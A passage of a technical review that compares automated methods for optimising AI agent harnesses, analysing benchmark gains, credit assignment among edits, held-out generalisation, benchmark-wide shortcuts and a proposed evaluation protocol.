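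On the other two benchmarks, some differences in the paper's discussion do not match its tables. According to the tables, accuracy on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 37.3% to 46.9%, a gain of 9.6 points, which put AutoSaddler 4.4 points ahead of GEPA. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 50.0%, 6.7 points ahead of Meta-Harness. The 50.0% score came from the better of two AutoSaddler harnesses tested on the same 40 tasks, and the other scored 45.0%.

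AutoSaddler also shows how much a validation score can overstate the quality of the selected harness. Accuracy on the GAIA2 validation tasks rose by 24.6 points to a peak of 72.3%, while accuracy on the test tasks rose by 9.0 points. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the simulated people. But a large gap is to be expected, because the search chose the best of 21 harnesses on 65 validation tasks and had also used the validation results to write its edits.

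Removing the list of edit types made the optimiser's edits less varied. Without the list and the two-stage schedule, 91.5% of its edits changed only text. This matters because text edits seemed more likely to break tasks that had been passing. After a text edit, 17% of the training tasks that had passed failed, compared with 8% after a code edit, while the two kinds repaired failing tasks about equally often (58% and 55%). A reminder attached to a common tool affects every task that uses the tool, whereas a repaired function usually affects only the calls that were going wrong.

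However, the evidence for this difference is weak. The search generated 39 edits, which at three tasks per batch gives at most 117 before-and-after comparisons, so the two rates could differ by only a few tasks. Some regressions will also have been chance failures that would have happened without any edit. Rerunning the unedited harness on the same batches would show how many.

### Credit assignment among edits accepted together

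A harness update often contains several edits. Jiang and colleagues' optimiser, for instance, can respond to several groups of errors at once, and the gate accepts or rejects the update as a whole. The update's score therefore does not show which edits to keep. The gate may reject a useful new tool because a bad prompt rule came with it, or accept a bad rule because the tool made up for the damage.

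The simplest check is to remove one edit at a time and measure how far accuracy falls. This works if the edits act independently. But suppose accuracy is 40% without either of two edits, 40% with just one and 50% with both, as could happen with the two repairs in the Venmo example. Removing either edit then lowers accuracy by 10 points, so adding the two drops together gives the edits 20 points of credit for a 10-point gain.

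The opposite case is more dangerous. If two edits prevent the same mistake, accuracy may be 50% with either or both. Removing one costs nothing, so each looks worthless, and an optimiser that deleted both would lose the entire gain. The interaction between edits $a$ and $b$ is

$$I=\hat J(a,b)-\hat J(a)-\hat J(b)+\hat J(\text{neither}),$$

which is +10 points in the first case and −10 in the second. Measuring it requires every combination. Two edits have four combinations, but five edits have 32.

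Even the simple check takes many runs. If two harnesses each run once on 40 tasks with 60% accuracy, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 11 points. For a five-point difference to be twice its standard error, each version would need nearly 770 runs. Testing edits separately from the start avoids some of this work, but an edit that helps only in combination with another will then look useless.

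Late in its search, at iteration 46, AutoSaddler combined eight reminders and rules from three earlier versions into one harness, and validation accuracy dropped by 12.3 points, or eight tasks. The optimiser concluded that the agent had too many instructions and kept only four conservative edits, after which accuracy recovered to 69.2%. The recovery doesn't show which discarded edits caused the drop, or whether any was harmful alone.

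### Attaching a prediction to each edit

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses predictions to divide credit among edits without testing each one separately. The optimiser works on a coding agent whose prompt, tools, skills, memory and control code are separate files. It commits each edit separately to version control and records the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break.

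In the next round, a program compares these predictions with the tasks that actually improved or got worse. The optimiser uses this comparison to decide whether to keep, refine or reverse each edit. If the same kind of failure persists after two rounds of fixes to one component, the optimiser is instructed to undo those fixes and try a different component.

Suppose one edit is expected to fix tasks 3 and 8, and another is expected to fix task 15. If only task 15 improves after a single round of runs, the second edit gets the credit and the first becomes a candidate for removal. The method works less well when two edits are expected to fix the same task, or when a task not listed under any edit gets worse. It also assumes that if the tasks an edit was expected to fix now pass, the edit is the reason.

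The optimiser was much better at predicting fixes than regressions. Over nine rounds, 33.7% of the fixes it predicted occurred, and it had predicted 51.4% of the fixes that occurred. Random guesses would have scored 6.5% and 10.6%. For regressions, the figures were only 11.8% and 11.1%, and random guesses would have scored about 5.5% on both.

Those baselines imply that about six of the 89 tasks improved and five got worse in an average round. Each task had two runs per round, so some of these changes were luck that nobody could have predicted. Still, an optimiser that retested only the tasks it had listed as at risk would have missed almost nine regressions in ten. Its predictions can help assign credit for gains, but finding regressions still requires testing a broad set of tasks.

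Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of harness optimisation raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They used the same 89 tasks to improve the harness, choose the best round and report the score. If all ten rounds had been equally good and every task had a 70% chance of success, the best round would still have scored about five points above the average, so selection could account for a good part of the 7.3-point gain. On the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, which the optimiser had not used, the optimised harness solved 75.6%, two more tasks than the initial harness.

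Lin and colleagues also added the final version of each component to the initial harness, one at a time.

| Harness | Accuracy | Tasks gained out of 89 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Initial | 69.7% | |
| Long-term memory only | 75.3% | +5 |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3 |
| Control code only | 71.9% | +2 |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2 |
| All four | 77.0% | +6.5 |

Lin and colleagues point out that the three positive gains add up to 11.1 percentage points, while the full harness gained 7.3, and conclude that the components interfere with one another. But their sum leaves out the loss from the prompt. Including it brings the total of the separate effects to eight tasks, only one and a half more than the full harness gained. The best sign of interference is on the 30 hardest tasks, where memory alone reached 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%, but that is a difference of only three tasks. According to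 Lin and colleagues, several components told the agent to recheck its work, which used up its time on long tasks.

### Whether early gains survive new tasks

Developers optimise a deployed agent more than once because users bring new kinds of task. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested what happens to the gains from the first round. Three optimisers each had 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the agents without further changes, and gave each optimiser another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

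RELAI-VCL, one of the three methods, is a product of RELAI, the company that employs all three of the paper's researchers. During its search, it rejects any edit that improves some tasks but breaks others that already worked. GEPA and Meta-Harness have no such rule. The table's results for the ten new tasks alone are calculated from the other scores, and the one for RELAI-VCL agrees with the 65% given in the paper.

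| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round one | Ten new tasks, after round one | All 22 tasks, after round two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial harness | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA's early gain did not carry over to new tasks, where the agent did worse than with no optimisation. The prompt had grown from five lines to 103, much of it lessons about particular training tasks. The agent's performance recovered once the new tasks were included in the search, by which time the prompt had reached 195 lines. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command had finished, and these helped on the new tasks at least as much as RELAI-VCL's edits did. RELAI-VCL's overall lead across all 22 tasks came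 from the 12 it had already used for optimisation.

In the second round, every harness Meta-Harness proposed scored below the existing one, and accuracy fell by nine points. A snapshot pool like that of Jiang and colleagues would have kept the earlier harness available and probably prevented most of the loss. The loss may therefore be due more to having no option to keep the existing harness than to any limit on what the optimiser could find.

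Wang and colleagues conclude that gains accumulated only when the search itself ruled out regressions. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it. RELAI-VCL can also edit more parts of the harness than the other two methods, and the comparison doesn't include a version of it without the rule against regressions. Each agent ran twice on each task, so GEPA's drop below the initial harness across all 22 tasks is one run out of 44, and RELAI-VCL's final lead over GEPA is two runs. The scores after round two also combine old and new tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the first round's improvement remained.

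A rule against any regression needs some allowance for chance. If 20 tasks worked before an edit and each has a 95% chance of working again, a harmless edit will keep all 20 only 36% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' tolerance of one task per batch is one such allowance. Another is to rerun only the tasks that appear to have broken, with both the old and the new harness, before rejecting the edit. This takes a few extra runs per edit and would also reveal tasks that had passed the first time by luck.

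## Testing whether the improvement holds on new tasks

Only held-out tasks can show how a finished harness handles new work. Some researchers who have run this test report large gains, and others report none.

### Gains on five datasets and in four other frameworks

Jiang and colleagues report the best score on all five datasets, but only the lead on CloudCoreNetwork-QA is large. With 1,000 test questions and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two harnesses has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the leads of up to 2.9 points on the other four datasets could easily be due to chance. Two of the five datasets, including CloudCoreNetwork-QA, are in-house, so the largest gain is hard for others to check.

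Each competing method changes only one part of the harness, so the comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of reference trajectories from the benefit of being free to edit more of it. Only the ablation on CloudCoreNetwork-QA begins to separate them.

Jiang and colleagues also moved the finished skills into four other agent frameworks. The gains ranged from zero on SearchQA in Hermes to 35 points on SpreadsheetBench in LAMAgent, so some skills work outside the harness they came from. But the questions came from the same datasets, so a rule that helps only on SpreadsheetBench would transfer between frameworks just as well as a general one. The 35-point gain may also be partly due to LAMAgent having had little support for spreadsheets beforehand.

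### Spending the same computation on repeated attempts

An optimiser runs the agent many times, but an agent also solves more tasks when it simply tries each one several times. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* compares the two approaches, giving each the same five attempts per task. The optimiser was Agentic Harness Engineering, the method of Lin and colleagues, without the component that looks up existing harnesses for the benchmark. The experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision of the 89 command-line tasks that repairs 28 of them.

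The table shows results averaged over the three models. In the first column of results, the agent had no unit tests (programs that check a solution), so it had to use its own judgement to choose or improve its answer. In the second, it had the tests, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Use of the five attempts | Without unit tests | With unit tests |
|---|---:|---:|
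| None (one attempt, initial harness) | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Each attempt revises the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness evolved for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolving a shared harness came last in both settings. With unit tests, a single attempt under the evolved harnesses succeeded 69.7% of the time, only 2.1 points above the initial harness, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from trying five times. The shared harness still trailed when Claude Opus 4.6 had ten attempts instead of five. With tests, the shared harness solved 86.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 88.7% for independent attempts and 94.4% for a separate harness per task.

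This is a fair comparison for someone who wants to solve these 89 tasks and no others. It is less fair to an optimiser whose harness will stay in use. Suppose optimisation takes $B$ runs and the agent then handles $N$ new tasks, once each. Spending the same total on repeated attempts would allow

$$1+\frac{B}{N}$$

attempts per task. Five rounds on 89 tasks take 445 runs. Spread over 89 new tasks, those runs buy five extra attempts each, but over 10,000 tasks they buy almost nothing. Most users also have no unit tests to tell them which attempt worked. A shared harness can therefore be worth its cost in the long run, provided that it helps on new tasks.

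The improvement did not hold on new tasks in the experiment that tested this. The researchers split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks and 34 test tasks. Accuracy on the test tasks went from 63.3% to 64.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed at 72.1% with GPT-5.4 and fell from 54.4% to 53.0% with GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2% both before and after optimisation. With twice the budget, Claude Opus 4.6 finished at 63.0%.

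The paper attributes the flat result to task-specific shortcuts, but its evidence fits at least as well with another explanation, that the optimiser may not have found much to improve. The clearest examples of memorised fixes, such as facts about one dataset written into the prompt, come from the runs that evolved a separate harness for each task. The edits to the shared harness were more general. They added instructions to produce output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, and they prevented the agent from finishing while a required file was missing. These edits had barely improved performance on single attempts even when the researchers evolved and tested the harness on the same 89 tasks.

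The test was also small. Each harness was run 204 times, twice on each of 34 tasks with each of three models, so the difference between two harnesses' average scores has a standard error of up to five points. A real improvement of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The same paper reports large gains on games, where the aim was to do well at one game rather than find a harness that transfers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. On its 25 public games, an agent that could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while playing scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, against 43.3 for the same agent with a fixed harness. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Scores are higher when levels are finished in fewer moves, and every version was allowed 2,000 moves per game. Much of the gain came from tools. In one game, an agent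 that could change only its memory misread the symbols on the screen and cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. An agent that could also write tools made one to compare symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

On five longer games and simulations from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. These results don't show whether a tool written for one game helps in the next.

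### Training on five benchmarks at once

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* reports a gain on held-out tasks, including some from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The starting harness was a 49-line program with a short prompt, one tool for running commands and a loop. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 60 fresh tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks that range from software repair to banking support. The same model, running in the same harness, then read the complete records of these attempts and edited the harness code. It could add up to 500 lines in the first round but only 100 in the last. The study introduced this limit after early versions filled up with patterns that applied only to single tasks.

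| Model | Average change on held-out tasks of the five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 points, not clearly different from zero |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Below the starting harness |

Three separate optimisation runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended at 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2%, each more than 4.5 points above the starting score, so luck in the search is unlikely to explain the higher average. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro improved in all three runs, while scores on the other three benchmarks rose in some runs and fell in others.

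Much of the gain may be due to the starting point, a 49-line program with no time limit on commands and no way to shorten long outputs or conversations. The optimiser added such features. The three improved harnesses ended up within about one point of Codex or Claude Code, the coding agents that engineers had built for general use. Optimisation had replaced a good deal of engineering work, but the resulting harnesses were not clearly better than the ones engineers had built.

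The GPT-5.6 Sol harness was also tested on five more benchmarks with unfamiliar kinds of task. Its average score was 12.5 points higher than at the start, but most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions. Its scores on the other four benchmarks changed little.

### Repairs that stay with the failed task

An optimiser may fix the tasks it has read without learning anything that helps on other tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this under deliberately harsh conditions in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. For each model, they collected tasks that it had failed in all three attempts. Three optimisers, including SkillOpt, then started with no past experience and learned only from failed runs, without seeing correct answers or success and failure labels.

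After each edit, the agent retried the failed tasks. On four simulated websites, it solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of them, depending on the model and site. Some of these successes were probably luck. If the agent solves a task one time in ten, it has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, and then a 10% chance of succeeding on a retry without any edit.

Held-out scores rarely rose, and some fell. On the site modelled on Reddit, one small Qwen model went from solving seven of 27 tasks to two. A larger one solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on a retry but dropped from 15 held-out tasks to 13. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 31.1 to 23.8 points out of 100 on a shopping benchmark. Among the exceptions, a Qwen model with SkillOpt rose from 21.6 to 32.2 on the same benchmark. Extending the search to 800 tasks in a simulated household did not close the gap.

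Poor diagnosis explains part of this. Annotators found a wrong or invented cause in 25% to 53% of the lessons drawn by four combinations of model and optimiser. But even correct lessons can fail to help on new tasks, because they can apply only to the steps of the task that produced them. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that the annotators had confirmed as correct, the final held-out score in four of five settings was still no better than with no lessons.

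With one Qwen model, learning only from successful runs raised held-out scores much further than learning from failures, even when the failures came with success marks and detailed feedback. This supports giving an optimiser working examples, but it doesn't show that comparing a failure with a reference for the same task helps, because the successes came from different, easier tasks.

### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

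Even a solid gain on held-out tasks can come from a shortcut. Every benchmark has a protocol for presenting its tasks, which includes file names, folders, the order of search results and the format of tool outputs. A harness can rely on a regularity in the protocol that isn't needed to solve the task. Zhu and colleagues call this a benchmark-wide shortcut. It still works on held-out tasks because they share the protocol.

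Their main example is OfficeQA, a set of 246 questions about US Treasury bulletins. More than half of the questions mention a scale such as millions, and in the text files supplied with the benchmark, 95.2% of unit statements appear directly above their tables. An instruction to look for the unit on that line will work on nearly every question, whether or not the optimiser has seen it, but will fail on documents that put the unit in a footnote. An instruction to keep track of units would still apply to those documents, because anyone answering these questions has to do that.

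To detect such shortcuts, Zhu and colleagues keep the tasks and change the protocol. Let $J_b(\theta)$ be the expected score of harness $\theta$ under protocol $b$, and let $\theta_0$ be the initial harness. The gain under that protocol, and the part of the original gain that disappears, are

$$G_b(\theta)=J_b(\theta)-J_b(\theta_0),\qquad \Delta_b(\theta)=G_{\text{rel}}(\theta)-G_b(\theta),$$

where "rel" stands for the protocol as released. If a change of format makes the tasks equally harder for both harnesses, the two drops cancel. A large $\Delta_b$ means that the improvement depended on the old format.

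The remedy they propose, CHASE, builds this test into optimisation:

1. The optimiser edits the harness and selects the best candidate on a set of search tasks.
2. A second agent, the Challenger, reads the runs and proposes eight changes to the protocol that might wipe out the gain.
3. A program rejects any change that alters the questions, answers, document contents, available tools or scoring, or that treats particular questions differently. Two of the remaining changes go on to a trial on separate tasks.
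4. The more damaging of the two then faces fresh tasks. On OfficeQA, it enters a permanent archive if it destroys at least 7.5 points of the gain.
5. From then on, the optimiser can keep only harnesses that lose at most five points of their gain under every archived change. The final harness runs once on sealed tasks.

### What changing the protocol revealed

Because nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real benchmark, Zhu and colleagues also built an artificial one. Syn-Ledger has 320 arithmetic tasks, each with twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the amounts the agent needs. Five features can indicate which two: the file name, the folder depth, the search rank, the record's position in the file and the file format. For each feature, seven-eighths of the useful documents in the released version have the favourable value. In the neutral version, no feature or combination of features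 separates useful documents from the rest.

The table gives the results on 208 sealed tasks. In this test, HarnessEvolve, Jiang and colleagues' method, had a reduced budget of three passes with three batches each.

| Method | Released version | Neutral version | Gain, released | Gain, neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initial harness | 81.9% | 15.2% | | |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% | +0.2 | +4.6 |
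| HarnessCompass | 80.4% | 14.7% | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% | +11.7 | +3.0 |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% | +5.3 | +23.1 |

HarnessEvolve performs best by a wide margin on the released version, and ordinary held-out testing would have ranked it first. On the neutral version, its gain is not clearly different from zero.

However, the initial harness, which no optimiser had changed, lost 67 points, so the neutral version is clearly much harder. More of the useful records sit far down the search results or on a second page of a file, and the agent still has only twelve tool calls. An edit that fixes errors in the released version may do little when the main obstacle is finding the records. The 8.7 points that HarnessEvolve lost therefore do not necessarily measure cheating. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that whether such a loss indicates a shortcut depends on which features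 the agent can rely on in actual use.

Results on real benchmarks support the same conclusion but are much less certain. On 21 sealed tasks from a revised SWE-Bench Pro, with five runs each, HarnessEvolve solved nine more runs than the initial harness. After the layout of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs changed, its lead fell to four runs, while CHASE's went from 12 to 11. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the Challenger added a meaningless tag to each search result that stated a shift of ten lines, without changing the text itself. This reduced one harness's gain by 9.8 points.

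On OfficeQA, the first harness that CHASE produced gained 8.2 points on its search tasks but scored 5.1 points below the initial harness once the format of the search results changed. The Challenger's hypothesis was that the harness relied on where units and notes appear, but the program made a simpler change, moving the returned text into a field with a different name. Moving the notes as well made almost no further difference. The harness was therefore sensitive to the output format, but the hypothesis about units remains a guess.

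CHASE's rule for keeping a harness can also reject a candidate that does better under both protocols than one it later accepts. In the second round, it rejected a candidate that gained 15.3 points under the released protocol and 9.2 under the changed one, because the 6.1-point difference exceeded the limit of five. In the third round, it accepted a harness that gained 4.1 points under the released protocol and none under the changed one. Requiring a minimum gain under every protocol would avoid this. However, each number comes from only two runs on 49 questions.

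The harness CHASE finally chose scored 68.9% on the sealed OfficeQA questions, against 68.0% for the initial harness, a difference well within the margin of error. On 90 questions about a different collection of documents, it scored 30.4%, compared with 27.0% for the initial harness and 24.1% for HarnessEvolve. CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve there is statistically significant, but its lead over the initial harness is not.

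Zhu and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If some combination of the archived changes removes every shortcut, the test results put an upper limit on how much of the gain depends on shortcuts. The limit includes an allowance for sampling error, which in the simplest case is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}}$$

for $m$ archived protocols and $n$ sealed tasks, with confidence $1-\alpha/2$. With two protocols, 76 questions and 95% confidence, the allowance is 68 points. Reducing it to five points would take about 14,000 questions. At present, the guarantee is a reason to expect the approach to work with enough data, not a useful limit on any measured gain.

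CHASE used 689 million tokens to optimise and select its OfficeQA harness, compared with 283 million for HarnessCompass, an optimiser published earlier in 2026 by Luan Zhang and colleagues. To help its harness generalise, HarnessCompass uses a fixed gate that rejects rules tied to one task, path or private name, and requires each remaining rule to state when it applies. A rule can be worded generally enough to pass this gate without being useful. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, HarnessCompass's final harness scored 64.0% on the sealed OfficeQA questions, below the initial harness. The gate had been adapted from software repair and ran with a different model, so the score may understate how well it works.

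### Why the results disagree

A poor initial harness leaves more to fix, which probably explains part of the gain from the 49-line program. But the quality of the initial harness does not explain every result. The Terminal-Bench experiments in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* also began with little more than a command-line tool, though one that already had a time limit, and found no gain. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments began with a carefully engineered harness and found a large gain. The gain seems to depend on how many failures the harness causes. A command-line tool is enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that a model can solve, and the remaining tasks may be too hard for the model. An agent that misreads symbols on a screen, however, needs a better tool.

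There is more evidence that the improvement depends on how similar the training and test tasks are. Questions about one company's telecoms network share tables and conventions, so a lesson from one question can help with hundreds of others. Terminal-Bench tasks include building a compiler and recovering a damaged database, and few lessons apply to both. The evolved harnesses also did worst where the tasks changed most. HarnessEvolve scored below the initial harness on the new OfficeQA documents, and scores barely changed on four of the five unfamiliar benchmarks in the multi-benchmark study. However, nobody has isolated the effect of similarity by testing one finished harness on tasks that range from similar to very different from its training set.

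Access to references does not determine whether an optimiser's improvements hold on new tasks. The multi-benchmark optimiser gained five points without references, although its records included successful runs. HarnessEvolve had references on Syn-Ledger, but most of its harness's gain vanished when the protocol changed. A reference can show how to reach an answer under one protocol, but it does not show which steps depend on that protocol. References may therefore help an optimiser find repairs without making those repairs more general.

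Stronger models did better in the multi-benchmark study, but each model used edits it had written itself. GPT-5.6 Luna may therefore have written poor edits or been unable to follow good ones. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* makes this distinction in its title. AutoSaddler offers some evidence that a weak model can benefit from a strong model's edits, since a harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Strong models don't always improve either, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped on the shopping benchmark.

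Chance could account for some of the remaining disagreement. A study with 34 test tasks can miss a gain of a few points, and a gain found in a single search might not appear in another. But chance is a poor explanation for the three consistent runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, or for a lead of more than 20 points on CloudCoreNetwork-QA. The most plausible reasons for those gains are task similarity and the number of failures that a harness can fix, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove this.

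### A test protocol

A better test would change one of these things at a time. The following order puts the cheapest safeguards first:

1. Separate the tasks by source before optimisation begins. Questions about the same document or repository should go into the same group, as they mostly did when Zhu and colleagues divided OfficeQA. Use one group for training, one for validation and one for the final test, and add a second test set from a related benchmark. Fix the final harness before opening either test set.
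2. Give every method the same computation, counting failed edits and validation runs. Include the initial harness with repeated attempts, and state how many future tasks the comparison assumes. To measure the value of references, compare two optimisers that can edit the same components, where only one receives references and both see the correct answers.
3. Repeat the whole optimisation at least three times and report every result. Running one finished harness three times measures only the variation in the agent. If separate searches differ by about two points, the average of three has a standard error of about 1.2 points.
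4. Change the protocol and run the initial and final harnesses again. Rename files, reorder search results or alter the output format, while a program checks that the questions, answers and available information stay the same. Report the gain under each version. Leave alone any feature that the agent's real tools guarantee.
5. Run the finished harness with a second model that took no part in optimisation. Then repeat the optimisation with the second model doing the tasks and the original model still writing the edits. This separates a model's ability to improve a harness from its ability to use one.
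6. Report regressions beside gains. On 100 tasks, a five-point gain can mean five repaired tasks and none broken, or 20 repaired and 15 broken, and users of those 15 would disagree that the agent had improved. Run the initial harness twice to see how often tasks change by chance. If 12 tasks that passed the first time fail the second, most of the 15 apparent regressions are probably noise.
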